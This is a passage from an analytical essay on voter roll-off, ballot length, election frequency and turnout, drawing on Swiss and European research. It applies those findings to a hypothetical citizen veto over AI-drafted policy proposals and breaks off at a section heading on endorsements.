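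The figure for position is more trustworthy than the one for importance. Within each legal type of proposition, the Swiss authorities generally list proposals in the order they met the legal requirements, which has no apparent connection with how much voters care about them. The importance ratings come from interviews after the vote, when people who skipped a question may be inclined to call it unimportant.

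On Swiss ballots with two to six propositions, each place further down the ballot raised the share of blank votes by 0.9 percentage points, a large effect compared with the average share of 4.1 percent. If every place had the same effect on longer ballots, more than a quarter of voters would leave the thirtieth question blank because of its position alone. The effect per place was much smaller on Los Angeles's much longer ballots, which suggests that it does not stay as high as in the Swiss data.

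This kind of sorting is attractive for a citizen veto, since residents who take the bus would answer the question about the bus line and those who drive would leave it to them. But voters decide whether to answer based on the benefit they perceive. Many will skip a proposal with a dull title even if it would harm them greatly, because they would have to spend time on it to discover that it matters.

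### Who leaves questions blank

In elections, some groups skip more than others. Uneven skipping like this would distort a veto more than skipping spread evenly across the population. Sweden holds its local and national elections on the same day, and about 2 to 3 percent fewer people vote in the local ones. *Selective Abstention in Simultaneous Elections* (2020) used Swedish population registers to find out who votes in only one. People from higher socio-economic backgrounds were less likely to do so, as were women, older people, immigrants and people who had moved less often. Apart from the result for immigrants, these patterns mostly match research on who votes at all, and the study argues that the same factors drive both turnout and selective abstention.

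In Los Angeles County, however, each place down the ballot reduced votes by about a seventh of a percent in precincts where many residents were people of colour, compared with a fifth of a percent in the county as a whole. Residents of those precincts were therefore, if anything, less sensitive to a contest's position. They may still have left more questions blank overall, since a group can skip many questions throughout the ballot.

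People also leave blanks for different reasons. Some US states let voters choose all of one party's candidates with a single mark, but they have to vote separately in any contest without party labels. *Understanding Nonpartisan Roll-off Among Straight Party Voters* found that, among people who used the single mark and skipped at least one of these contests, about half skipped all of them. When surveyed, those with a college education were more likely to say they had skipped on purpose, while those without one were more likely to be unsure whom they had voted for. Some of the blanks were therefore deliberate, but others may have come from people who thought they had already voted.

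A count of blanks would not distinguish voters who knowingly left a question to others from voters who wrongly believe they answered it. The difference matters for a veto, because the first group may be content with the outcome, while the second has lost its say without noticing.

### When a blank is better than a guess

A voter who weighs effort against benefit may still answer without reading, because guessing takes no effort once she has the ballot. Feddersen and Pesendorfer argue that such a guess is often worse than a blank, even when she has a slight idea which answer is right.

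Suppose two residents who want the same outcome vote on whether to veto a proposal, and a coin toss settles a tie. One has studied the proposal and knows whether it is good, while the other knows only that nine in ten proposals of this kind are bad. If the uninformed resident abstains, the informed one decides and they always get the right result. If she votes No, she changes nothing when the proposal is bad, because the informed resident also votes No. When the proposal is good, her vote creates a tie, and the proposal has a 50 percent chance of being vetoed. Her No vote is 90 percent likely to be right, but it lowers their chance of the right result from 100 to 95 percent.

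If a third resident joins them and also votes No based only on the odds, the two uninformed residents outvote the informed one whenever the proposal is good. The chance of the right result falls to 90 percent, and the informed resident's knowledge no longer affects the outcome.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the *swing voter's curse*. A vote matters only when the other votes are tied or within one of a tie, so an uninformed voter should consider what is probably true in that situation rather than in general. If informed people are voting for the right answer, her vote is most likely to make a difference when it cancels one of theirs. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that an uninformed voter who would be equally happy to vote either way does strictly better by abstaining, even if voting takes no effort. In a large election where people behave this way, the winner is almost always the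 option a fully informed electorate would have chosen.

This is why blanks from the 9,700 non-readers in the town with the bus line did less harm than coin tosses. Roll-off alone is therefore not a sign that a veto is failing.

People do seem to behave somewhat like this. *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory* found that participants partly adjusted their votes, as if they were aware of the curse, and that turnout and the quality of the group's decisions came close to what the theory predicts. McMurray (2010) looked for the same behaviour in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. People who were probably better informed, judging by traits such as education and age, voted more. But people with the same level of information voted less if others in their state were better informed, as they would if they were leaving the decision to those who knew more.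 Other differences between the states could also explain this.

The theory leaves room for some people with modest knowledge to vote. Feddersen and Pesendorfer assume that voters either know the truth or know only the general odds, but most real voters are somewhere in between. *Aggregating Information by Voting* models voters who share a common interest but have many levels of expertise. It finds that the best level of participation can include voters with less than average expertise, though it still leaves the knowledge of those who abstain unused.

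The argument depends heavily on voters sharing a common interest. If the people who read the bus proposal are mainly drivers and shopkeepers along the old route, a passenger who leaves the question blank is leaving the decision to people who are better informed but want a different outcome. The Swedish results make this a practical concern. If poorer citizens skip more questions, the remaining votes will reflect the interests of richer ones, however well informed those voters are.

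Feddersen and Pesendorfer include some partisans, who vote the same way whatever the facts, and the best response is for some uninformed voters to offset the larger partisan camp while the rest abstain. Suppose 2,000 residents will always vote Yes on the new bus route and 1,000 will always vote No. If all the uninformed residents abstain, the Yes side starts with a lead of 1,000, which may be too much for the informed voters to overcome when the proposal is bad. About 1,000 uninformed residents should therefore vote No to cancel the lead, and the rest should leave the question blank. This would work only if they knew roughly how large each camp was on every proposal, without having read any of them.

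Abstaining also helps only if other voters have studied the question. That is fairly safe to assume when the ballot has only a few questions. When it has hundreds, most voters may skip the same obscure proposal, each assuming that someone else has read it, and leave the decision to a handful of partisans or people who vote No out of habit. An uninformed voter can't tell from the ballot whether 300 people have studied a question carefully or none have.

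The model also assumes that voters know whether they have learned the truth. A real voter who has seen a misleading headline may feel well informed and vote with confidence, and a tired one may mark No down the page without considering what she knows. The San Diego results suggest that fatigue produces both more blanks and more reliance on shortcuts. The blanks may leave the decision to better-informed voters, but the shortcuts add votes that all lean the same way.

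## Do voters know less and choose worse when there is more to decide?

Counts of blanks and No votes don't show whether people voted correctly, so researchers judge that indirectly, mostly from surveys. Much of the evidence comes from interviews held after almost every Swiss national vote since 1981.

### Measuring the quality of a vote

The simplest measure is voters' knowledge, which interviewers test by asking people to name the propositions they have just voted on and say what each was about. The answers show whether a proposal reached people, but they are an imperfect guide to how well people voted. A voter can describe a proposal accurately and still misjudge how it would affect her. Another who can't describe it may have followed the advice of a group she trusts and voted as she would have after studying it.

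Correct voting, which means voting in line with one's own preferences, is closer to what matters. *Correct Voting in Direct Legislation* estimates it by comparing voters' stated positions on an issue with their votes. In the town with the bus line, a resident who wants the bus to keep serving the hospital but votes for a route that misses it has voted incorrectly. The study examined three very different Swiss propositions from November 2009 and found that most voters voted correctly. Whether they did so depended mainly on what they knew about the proposal, although shortcuts sometimes helped. The method can't detect when a voter's position itself rests on a mistake, so a correct vote is a slightly lower standard than a fully informed one.

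Researchers can also measure how far people's votes stray from what their political views and other traits would predict. The probit, the usual statistical model for Yes-or-No choices, assumes that random influences on the vote are equally strong for everyone. *Supersized votes* (Selb 2008) uses a heteroscedastic probit, which lets the strength of those influences vary, for example with the number of propositions on the ballot.

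Suppose a voter's views favour a proposal by one unit on some scale, and random influences typically push her one unit either way. Under the model, she has an 84 percent chance of voting Yes. If a longer ballot doubles the size of the random influences, the chance falls to 69 percent, so her vote becomes a less reliable sign of her views even though they haven't changed.

Selb found that Swiss voters had more difficulty turning their preferences into choices when a ballot held several propositions (cited in Hessami and Resnjanskij 2018, *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias*). This suggests worse voting but doesn't prove it, because votes that don't match measured preferences can also reflect good reasons that the researchers didn't measure. Long ballots may contain more propositions on which general political views are a poor guide.

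### More questions on the Swiss ballot

The most thorough test of whether long ballots overload voters is *Overstrained Citizens?* by Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier (2019). They expected the quality of decisions to rise at first as the number of votes grows, because citizens would get more practice and newspapers would have more reason to explain policy. They expected it to fall once votes became very frequent, because each proposition would get less time from voters, less media coverage and less campaigning by the parties.

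They combined three data sets covering more than 3,500 national and cantonal propositions to find out which side of the peak Switzerland is on. The first held official results from each canton between 1981 and 2015, the second held interviews conducted after national votes over the same period, and the third came from a household survey that had repeatedly questioned the same people about politics since 1999.

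The Swiss government decides how many national propositions to put to a vote on one day and usually schedules the most important ones alone, so a simple comparison of long and short ballots would be misleading. Stutzer and colleagues therefore relied mainly on cantonal propositions, which arrive in the same envelope. The number of cantonal propositions had no apparent connection with the number or importance of the national ones that day. Cantonal deadlines also leave officials little room to choose a convenient date. Basel-Stadt, for example, must hold a vote on a citizens' initiative within 24 months of the debate in its parliament.

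People were about 6 percentage points more likely to recall the content of a national proposition when it was the only one on the ballot than when there were two, though part of that gap is probably because propositions voted on alone tend to be more important. Going from two national propositions to four or more lowered knowledge by a further 2 points, but that drop could be due to chance.

The cantonal comparison provided firmer evidence. When five or more cantonal propositions shared the ballot, people were 2.2 percentage points less likely to recall the content of a national one, which 76 percent of all respondents could do on average. Recall of its title fell more. The loss of knowledge was similar when the researchers left out people who hadn't voted, so it wasn't caused by longer ballots drawing less informed people to the polls. Graduates knew more on average, but their knowledge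 fell about as much as everyone else's when the ballot grew.

Otherwise they found no consistent sign of overload. Blank votes tended to increase on the longest ballots, but turnout was 1.9 percentage points higher when there were five or more cantonal propositions. Voters did not favour the status quo more on longer ballots, although Selb's earlier work had suggested they would. They also did not follow parties at the political extremes more often.

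After twelve months with 13 or more national propositions, people seemed slightly better informed about the current ones. In busy periods, they felt a little more influential and more satisfied with democracy. Going from the quietest period to the busiest raised satisfaction by 0.22 points on a ten-point scale.

A 2.2-point drop in knowledge would only slightly reduce the share of correct votes. Suppose people who know a proposal's content vote correctly 90 percent of the time and the rest 60 percent of the time (both figures are invented). If 2.2 percent of voters move from the first group to the second, the share of correct votes falls by less than one percentage point.

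Stutzer and colleagues limit their conclusion to the numbers of propositions they observed. No polling day in their data had more than nine national propositions, and only about a tenth of their observations came from ballots with four or more cantonal ones. Swiss voters also decide on different days through the year, which the researchers think may protect them from overload. They say they might reconsider if the number of propositions rose a great deal, for example because campaigners could collect signatures electronically.

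A ballot with 360 AI-drafted proposals would have forty times as many questions as the longest national ballot in this study. If the inverted U is right, quality must fall somewhere beyond the Swiss range, but the data can't show where the decline begins or how steep it is. The data suggest that a citizen veto over ten or twenty proposals a year would not overwhelm people who are used to voting on policy.

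### When an election falls on the same day

The extra decision can also be an election. *Concurrent Elections, the Calculus of Voting, and Political Decisions* (Schmid 2016, preliminary draft) studies this in Switzerland, where cantons elect their own governments and parliaments on different dates. Voters across the country decide on the same national propositions on the same day, but only some also have a cantonal election. Schmid compared the two groups using interviews with about 72,000 people from 1981 to 2010.

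Holding an election on the same day as a vote on national propositions raised turnout for the propositions by 8.4 percentage points. Among those who voted, the share who found the decision difficult rose by 6.1 points, and the share who could recall both a proposition's title and its content fell by 3.1 points. Yet voters consulted slightly more sources of information, such as newspapers and the official booklet.

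Knowledge among voters may have dropped because the extra voters knew less to begin with, rather than because the election distracted people. In Schmid's sample, 67.6 percent of voters could recall both title and content, compared with 42 percent of non-voters. If turnout among the respondents rises from 63 to 71.4 percent and the new voters know as much as the average non-voter, knowledge among voters falls by 3 points, almost the whole drop, without anyone becoming less informed. The drop was also larger among people who vote irregularly, as this explanation would predict.

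Distraction may still play some part. An official at the Swiss Federal Chancellery told Schmid that the Chancellery's main concern in scheduling votes was that campaigns would focus on the most prominent proposition and crowd out information about the others. Consistent with that, knowledge fell mainly for propositions that voters thought less important. A citizen veto would be especially vulnerable, because one controversial proposal could dominate public debate while hundreds of others went to a vote on the same day.

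Concurrent elections had little effect on how people voted overall. The share of blank votes in the official results rose by 0.4 percentage points, from which Schmid infers that about 5 percent of the extra voters left the national questions blank.

### Complicated proposals and difficult wording

One complicated proposal can burden a voter more than several simple ones. Hessami and Resnjanskij studied 223 national propositions in Switzerland, using the number of words the official information booklets took to explain each one as a proxy for its complexity. Word count predicted behaviour equally well for people who hadn't used the booklet, so the effect can't come just from the tedium of reading it.

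More complex propositions got fewer Yes votes. A proposition at the 90th percentile of complexity would win 5.6 percentage points less support than if it were at the 10th. If complexity rose by this much, another 12 percent of the propositions in the sample would fail.

Complexity also affects who votes. Some people who would have rejected a complicated proposition stay at home instead, which makes the electorate less hostile to it. Hessami and Resnjanskij allowed for this by estimating the decision to take part together with the decision to vote Yes or No. Had they not, the effect of complexity on the result would have looked almost 50 percent larger. In another version of the study, also titled *Complex ballot propositions, individual voting behavior, and status quo bias*, one standard deviation of extra complexity went with 5.3 points more rejection, and correcting for who took part reduced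 this by 2.3 points.

Less educated citizens were more likely than highly educated ones to abstain and to vote No, and both gaps were about twice as large for very complex propositions as for simple ones. As in the swing voter's curse, their abstention may leave the decision to better-informed voters, but it also makes the result less representative.

Hessami's earlier *How do voters react to complex choices in a direct democracy?* counted the subjects that each proposition covered and found that support rose with the number of subjects up to a point, then fell. A proposition with several parts can attract a wider range of supporters, but voters find it harder to work out what it would mean for them. If operators bundled AI-drafted proposals to shorten the ballot, a modest bundle might therefore survive even if its parts would fail separately, while a very large one might fail even if most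 of its contents were popular.

Ballot wording can make even a simple proposal hard to understand. Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks US elections, examined 164 state ballot measures for 2026. Readers needed an average of 17 years of education to understand the titles, about the level of a first-year graduate student, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *2026 ballot measures are written at a graduate-school reading level, report finds* (2026). One Kansas title was 927 words long. The summaries required an average of 15 years, but many measures had no summary, and many voters read only the title. Difficulty depended more on the state than on the subject. Colorado's titles required an average of 33 years, while those in Kentucky, Massachusetts and Tennessee averaged 10.

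Ballot measures have long been hard to read, with no clear trend. Ballotpedia (2025) reported that understanding them required an average of 19 years of education in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Are Your State's Ballots Difficult to Understand?* (2011) reported that the political scientists Shauna Reilly and Sean Richey found an average of about 17 for measures between 1997 and 2007, when the average American read at an eighth-grade level.

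No school offers 33 years of education, and such scores say as much about the formula as about the text. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which both Ballotpedia and the political scientists used, works out the grade level like this:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A title of one 100-word sentence, averaging 1.7 syllables per word, scores about 43. If an editor splits it into five 20-word sentences, the score drops to about 12, although the words and the policy are practically the same. The formula does not measure how difficult the ideas are.

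Still, Reilly and Richey compared 1,211 measures and found that voters skipped a measure more often when its wording scored as harder to read, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability scores, 2026* (2026). Their analysis accounted for differences between states and years, but measures with harder wording may also be duller or more complicated, so people might have skipped them anyway.

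An AI drafter could easily write short sentences, so poor readability is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. Making the wording fair is harder. *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* describes a survey experiment in which the description of a measure could change the result, even on contentious questions of individual rights. The operators of an AI drafter could therefore make a veto less likely by choosing a flattering description, and a simple, readable one might work best.

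### When a poorly informed majority decides well

Even if voters know less and make more mistakes, the majority may still reach the right decision. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785, now called the *jury theorem*. Suppose a question has a right answer, each voter is slightly more likely than not to find it, and voters make their mistakes independently. Then the majority is more likely to be right as the electorate grows, and is almost certain to be right when the electorate is very large.

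If each of 10,001 voters has a 51 percent chance of being right, about 5,100 of them will be right on average. Chance typically moves that number by about 50 either way. The majority is wrong only if 5,000 or fewer voters are right, which is about 100 below the average, or twice the typical variation. The majority is therefore right about 98 percent of the time.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 101 voters is right | Majority of 1,001 voters is right | Majority of 10,001 voters is right |
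|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 42% | 26% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50.5% | 54% | 62% | 84% |
| 51% | 58% | 74% | 98% |

Adding voters doesn't improve a majority's decision if each voter has a 50 percent chance of being right, and makes it worse if the chance is lower. But a large electorate can choose well even when voters know very little, as long as their votes lean slightly towards the right answer.

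On most policies people want different things, so no single vote is right for everyone, but the theorem can be adapted to such cases. Suppose 60 percent of a town's 10,000 voters would oppose a proposal if they were informed, and 40 percent of voters on each side mark the wrong box. The No share would then be 52 percent on average, and the town would almost certainly veto the proposal. The kind of scatter Selb studied may therefore do little harm when one side has a clear majority. If informed opinion were split 52 to 48 against the proposal, the same rate of mistakes would leave the No share at 50.4 percent on average, and the town would veto the proposal only about 79 percent of the time.

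The mistakes also have to be about equally common on both sides. Suppose 60 percent of voters would support a complicated but good proposal if they understood it. If 30 percent of them vote No out of caution and 10 percent of the opponents vote Yes by mistake, the Yes share falls to 46 percent and the proposal fails. Hessami and Resnjanskij's results suggest that complexity produces this kind of lopsided error, which a larger electorate would not correct.

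Getting voters to judge independently is harder than getting each to be right slightly more than half the time, because thousands may read the same misleading title, hear the same rumour or follow the same mistaken endorsement. Suppose each voter has a 52.5 percent chance of being right on four proposals in five, but a misleading title lowers that chance to 45 percent on the fifth. The average is still 51 percent, but a majority vote among 10,001 people, or even ten million, would be right only about 80 percent of the time, because it would get nearly every proposal with a misleading title wrong.

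Condorcet's jury theorem takes voters' knowledge as given. In *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2006), the economist César Martinelli combined the theorem with Downs's rational ignorance. In the model, each voter learns less as the electorate grows, and eventually learns almost nothing. Yet the majority can remain likely to choose correctly, however large the electorate becomes, provided that the first bits of information take almost no effort to acquire.

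Suppose the first piece of information takes no effort to learn and each further piece takes a little more effort than the one before. If the electorate becomes four times as large, the chance that one vote is decisive falls by about half, so each voter learns about half as much. With four times as many voters, each leaning half as strongly towards the right answer, that answer's lead in votes doubles. Random variation in the count also doubles, so the majority is about as likely to be right as before.

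The argument fails if learning even a little about a proposal takes effort. In a large enough electorate, nobody would then learn anything, and the result would be no better than a coin toss. Citizens may pick up a little about a single well-publicised proposal from small talk, but a citizen who receives 3,000 proposals a year will have to look up most of them to learn anything about them.

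## Does being asked to vote more often lower turnout?

Officials could shorten each ballot by holding votes more often. With 1,440 proposals a year, voting every week instead of four times a year would cut each ballot from 360 questions to about 28. But a citizen who wants a say on everything would then have to vote 52 times a year, and voter fatigue might leave few people voting.

A simple comparison of countries can't show whether frequent votes lower turnout. Switzerland votes often and has low turnout, only 46.7 percent in the 2023 federal elections. But its elections also rarely affect the make-up of the government, which could also explain the low turnout, as the political scientist Andreas Goldberg says in Swissinfo's *Why voter turnout is so low in Switzerland*. Some theories predict that frequent elections raise turnout, Garmann (2017) notes in *Election frequency, choice fatigue,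 and voter turnout*.

### One index for every kind of vote

In *Election Frequency and Voter Turnout* (2023), Kostelka, Krejcova and colleagues assembled a database of all significant elections and referendums in 22 European democracies between 1939 and 2019. Switzerland is not among them. They measured how often a country had recently voted with an index in which each past vote adds e^(−*t*), where *t* is the number of years since that vote. A vote held yesterday adds almost 1, one from a year ago 0.37 and one from two years ago 0.14.

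The *Appendices to the paper “Election Frequency and Voter Turnout”* report that when the index rose by one, turnout in national parliamentary elections was 2.9 percentage points lower, compared with an average turnout of 75 percent. One extra vote shortly before a parliamentary election was therefore associated with turnout nearly three points lower, and one a year earlier with turnout about one point lower. The estimates compare each country with itself over time, after allowing for its long-term trend. The estimate stayed between 2.6 and 3.1 points whichever country the researchers left out.

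The index combines every kind of vote, on the assumption that each one adds to the same burden, whatever it decides. In separate estimates, each kind was associated with lower turnout.

| Kind of earlier vote | Loss of turnout in a parliamentary election soon afterwards, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| National election | 3.6 |
| European Parliament election | 3.0 |
| Regional or local election | 2.7 |
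| Referendum | 2.0 |

Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly two points either way, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

The figure for referendums is the most relevant to a citizen veto. If veto votes tire people as referendums do, they will reduce turnout in parliamentary elections as well as in later veto votes. Frequent veto votes could therefore weaken the elections through which citizens tell the AI drafter's operators what they want.

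Frequent voting seems to reduce turnout more in less important contests. A one-point rise in the index was associated with a turnout loss of 3.9 points in municipal elections, 6.4 in European ones and 8.7 in regional ones. The estimated loss for referendums was 5.2 points, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Most AI-drafted proposals would interest people less than a national election does, so the larger figures are probably the better guide to how much turnout on them would fall.

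Kostelka and colleagues also used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, an international survey project, to test whether parties can overcome this fatigue. When few votes had taken place recently, people contacted by a party had odds of voting about two thirds higher than people who were not. When the index stood at one, their odds were only about a third higher. Parties did not contact people noticeably less in busy periods, so the contact itself seemed to become less effective. A campaign group trying to rouse people against one harmful proposal among hundreds would face the same difficulty, because those people would already have heard many such appeals.

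### Natural experiments in England and Hesse

Something else might have changed in a country at the same time as the number of votes it held, so Kostelka and colleagues also looked for cases in which only some voters had faced an extra election. In England in 2017, some areas held local elections in May, five weeks before a general election that the prime minister had called at short notice. Of the 533 English constituencies, 317 had held at least some local elections and 216 had held none.

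Between the 2015 and 2017 general elections, turnout rose by 3.7 points in constituencies without local elections in 2017 and by 2.4 points in those with them. Estimates of how much the local elections reduced turnout range from 0.4 to 1.6 points, depending on the method and on which other differences between constituencies the researchers controlled for. The constituencies that had local elections in 2017 usually had turnout about three points higher than the others. That lead shrank to 1.8 points in 2017 and returned to 3 points in 2019, which suggests that the fatigue was temporary.

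The English effect is smaller than the comparison of countries would predict. According to the index, a local election held five weeks beforehand should lower turnout by about 2.5 points. The national figures may exaggerate the effect of a single extra vote, perhaps because they also reflect other changes at the same time.

Garmann had earlier studied a similar situation in the German state of Hesse. Voters there elect their federal, state and European parliaments and their municipal councils on common dates, but 426 municipalities and 26 districts choose their mayors and district heads on their own dates. One town might therefore vote for the European Parliament a month after electing a mayor, while a neighbouring town had last elected one more than two years before. Garmann found that turnout fell significantly when two elections came close together, and fell more when people thought the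 later one less important. He found no effect in federal elections, the most important ones.

Kostelka and colleagues obtained his data and reproduced his results, but they thought his method might have hidden an effect in federal elections. He had assumed that each additional day since the last local election had the same effect on turnout, so the difference between 10 and 100 days counted as much as the difference between 800 and 890. If fatigue fades quickly, most of the effect should appear in the first few weeks. So they compared municipalities that had held a local election in the previous 100 days with those that had not. Federal turnout was 0.43 percentage points lower in the first group, and 0.88 points lower once they added the 2013 election.

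Only 6 percent of their observations fell within the 100 days, so this result rests on about 150 cases. But it doesn't depend on that cut-off. When they let the effect fade gradually, as in their index, a local election 100 days earlier lowered federal turnout by about 0.6 points.

They also estimated the effect of all earlier votes in Hesse, including statewide ones, and found a larger loss of 1.1 points for a vote 100 days earlier and 0.5 points for one a year earlier. Because everyone in the state faces a statewide vote on the same day, they had to compare different federal elections for this estimate. Other differences between those elections might explain part of the loss.

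### When staying at home becomes acceptable

Downs's reasoning has trouble explaining why so many people vote at all, since one vote so rarely decides anything. Later researchers added a sense of duty to the calculation, so that a person votes if

*p* × *B* − *C* + *D* > 0

where *C* is the effort of voting and *D* is the satisfaction of doing what a good citizen should. Kostelka (2025), in *Understanding Voter Fatigue*, argues that this duty is conditional. People believe that good citizens vote as long as the effort stays reasonable, and frequent elections can make voting every time seem like too much to ask.

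Kostelka tested the idea in late 2023 with 12,221 people in Czechia, France, Poland, Romania and Slovakia, after registering his hypotheses in advance. Each person read one of five randomly assigned versions of a short story about Peter, a regular voter who felt busy at work and did not vote in a parliamentary election. In the first version, it was the only election that year. In three others, Peter had already voted that year in a presidential, a municipal or a European election. In the fifth, he had voted in all three. Participants then rated Peter's decision not to vote from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable).

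The average rating was 4.48 when there had been no other election. It was about 0.2 points higher across the four versions with earlier elections, and 0.4 points higher in the version with three earlier elections. The effect of a municipal election alone was small enough to be chance, but there was no clear difference between types of election. This fits the decision to count all votes towards one index.

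A shift of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 10 is modest. Kostelka expects a larger effect on people's own behaviour, because people excuse themselves more readily than they excuse others. Peter also had an excuse in every version, which limited how much the number of elections could matter.

However, in the versions with more elections, Peter had also voted more often that year, so people may have forgiven him because of his voting record and not because there were so many elections. Either explanation would be a problem for a citizen veto. A resident who has voted on the first 200 proposals of the year may feel that she has done her share, and her neighbours may agree.

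### Who drops out

Nonnemacher (2021), in *Holding frequent national elections may lead to lower turnout in European Parliament*, counted the national votes each country held between one European Parliament election and the next. From 1979 to 2014, each additional national vote was associated with turnout about 1.5 percentage points lower in the European election. His model predicts turnout of 52 percent after one national vote and 42 percent after seven.

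He then used a survey from the 2019 European election to compare people with high and low interest in politics. As the number of national votes since 2014 rose from none to seven, the predicted chance of voting fell by 16.9 points among people with low interest, from 79.9 to 63 percent, but by only 3.9 points among people with high interest. The survey overstates how many people voted, since actual turnout in 2019 was 50.7 percent, but the contrast between the two groups is large.

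This may still be consistent with Kostelka's experiment, in which frequent elections made abstaining more acceptable to everyone, including people with a strong interest in politics or a strong sense of duty. A small change in attitude need not change behaviour. Someone who follows politics closely may become a little more tolerant of abstaining and still vote every time, while the same change may keep someone who was already unsure whether to vote at home.

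Interest can also outweigh fatigue. Turnout in European elections rose from 42.6 percent in 2014 to 50.7 percent in 2019, even though Spain and the United Kingdom had each held three national votes in between. Nonnemacher suggests that growing disagreement about the European Union may have led more people to vote. Under a citizen veto, turnout could rise in the same way for a few well-known proposals, but probably not for hundreds of obscure ones.

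### Different people on different days

Turnout on a single day understates how many people take part over time. If 45 percent vote in March and 45 percent in June, they may not be the same people. Some Swiss authorities record who took part in each vote, though not how they voted. These records are more reliable than surveys, in which people exaggerate how often they vote.

In the city of St Gallen, these records covered 18 voting days between 2010 and 2014. Dermont and Stadelmann-Steffen (2014), in *Die politische Partizipation der jungen Erwachsenen*, found that 82.7 percent of citizens had voted at least once and just over 15 percent had voted every time. The share who vote at least once over a series of votes is called cumulative turnout, a term the political scientist Uwe Serdült introduced in 2013. Swissinfo reports a similar pattern in Geneva, where Goldberg and his colleagues followed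 voters through anonymous codes. In Swiss surveys, by contrast, about 40 percent of people say they normally vote ten times out of ten.

| | Geneva, more than 30 voting days | St Gallen, 18 voting days | St Gallen, aged 18 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted every time | about 10% | about 15% | about 3% |
| Voted sometimes | about 80% | about 67% | about 76% |
| Never voted | about 10% | about 17% | about 21% |

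Cumulative turnout sets a low bar, because it counts anyone who took part in at least one of 18 votes. Dermont and Stadelmann-Steffen found that about a quarter of the electorate voted once or never, and about another quarter missed one vote at most. That still leaves about half who voted at least twice but also skipped at least two votes.

In *The Underexplored Species*, Sciarini, Cappelletti and colleagues (2015) use the term "selective voters" for people who decide at each vote whether to take part. Selective voting could be a sensible way to divide attention under a citizen veto, with a different but competent group voting on each proposal.

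The St Gallen figures give this hope some support. In September 2013, when the country voted on whether to abolish compulsory military service, turnout rose clearly among people aged 18 to 25 and was below that group's average among people aged 66 to 75. The young also turned out relatively strongly for votes on unemployment insurance, longer holidays and passive smoking. But three of these four proposals were comparatively simple, so the young may have responded to simplicity as much as to their own interests. On most voting days, turnout in all age groups moved more or less together, which one would not expect if each group chose its own subjects.

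People also do not take equal turns at voting. About one in five young people in St Gallen missed all 18 voting days. Average turnout among the young was about 33 percent, so if each of them had a one-in-three chance of voting on each day, independently of the other days, fewer than one in a thousand would have missed all 18. Turnout among the young stayed below 40 percent on every voting day, while turnout among people aged 66 to 75 never fell below 56 percent, so the older group always had more influence for its size.

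Selective voters tend to have little interest in politics, little political knowledge and no strong party loyalty, according to an earlier Swissinfo report on the study by Sciarini and colleagues, so they are not usually specialists either. In these respects they resemble people who never vote, although particular campaigns can bring them out. Simon Lanz, one of the researchers, told the journalist Felix Schindler that people who always vote tend to be well informed. When selective voters stay at home, the remaining voters therefore probably know more on average, but this is reassuring only if they want the same outcomes as everyone else.

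Swiss scholars disagree about how much low turnout matters. Goldberg thinks it is legitimate to let interested people decide, and sees low turnout as a problem only when certain groups never take part. The legal scholar Léonie Marti objects that the same social groups tend to stay away for structural reasons, which turns direct democracy into a privilege for people whom politicians already listen to. She is concerned about people who abstain because they are overloaded, but does not object to abstaining in protest or because a proposal seems unimportant.

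These motives can't be separated using the registers, which record only whether a person voted. But a citizen veto over many proposals would add to the overload that worries Marti, and Nonnemacher's results suggest that people with little interest in politics would stop voting first. Goldberg's test would then be harder to pass, because more people who vote sometimes might stop voting altogether.

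### From four voting days a year to fifty-two

Even Switzerland holds national votes on only three or four Sundays a year. Voters seem to cope at that pace, and Stutzer and colleagues found no loss of knowledge after a busy year. A weekly veto would go far beyond the existing evidence, since the highest value of the European index in the data for the 22 countries was 3.3. The next table gives the value the index would settle at if votes took place at regular intervals, and how much turnout in parliamentary elections would fall if each point still lowered it by 2.9 percentage points.

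| Voting days a year | Index just before the next vote | Implied loss of turnout, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 12 | 11.5 | 33 |
| 52 | 51.5 | 148 |

The figure for weekly votes is impossible, so the relation must stop holding at some voting frequency, and the data don't show which. In the index, the effect of a vote halves about every eight months, so people recover if they get a rest, but they never would with a vote every week.

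Voting by phone would save citizens the trip to a polling station, and a weekly vote might become a habit. But Kostelka's experiment concerns people's sense of duty, which easier voting would not necessarily restore. Online communities that vote continuously are a closer comparison than national elections, and participation in them is often very low.

Another way to make a rough estimate is to assume that people are willing to vote a fixed number of times a year. With four voting days and a turnout of 45 percent, the average citizen votes 1.8 times a year. If that number stayed the same when votes became weekly, turnout would be about 3.5 percent. Each week's proposals would then be decided by about 350 people in the town of 10,000 and about 350,000 in the country of ten million.

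Kostelka recommends holding several elections on the same day, which tends to raise turnout. With 1,440 proposals a year open to citizen veto, combining votes this way would put hundreds of questions on each ballot. Officials could shorten the ballots only by adding voting days or reducing the number of proposals.

Low turnout alone would not ruin the veto. A citizen who spends 24 hours a year on review and tries to vote on all 1,440 proposals has one minute for each, whether they arrive weekly or quarterly. If she takes part in only two weeks of the year, she has about 26 minutes for each of the 55 proposals she sees. Weekly votes could therefore be more careful than quarterly ones if citizens took turns like this and spread themselves evenly over the weeks.

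Voters who can choose when to take part probably wouldn't turn out for every vote. Dermont and Stadelmann-Steffen, drawing on earlier Swiss research, explain that proposals of little interest bring out only the people who always vote, and that occasional voters join them when a subject attracts attention. Turnout might therefore reach half the electorate in a week with one famous proposal, and fall to the few who always vote in a week of minor ones, such as tuna quotas and walnut paperwork.

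## Can endorsements replace reading?

Few citizens will ever study a tuna quota. A voter could still vote correctly on one if a group that shares her interests, such as a fishing union, a conservation group or a party, had studied it and told her how to vote. Following that advice would take her a few seconds. If endorsements like this work, 29 seconds for each of 3,000 proposals a year may be enough.

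### Five insurance measures in California

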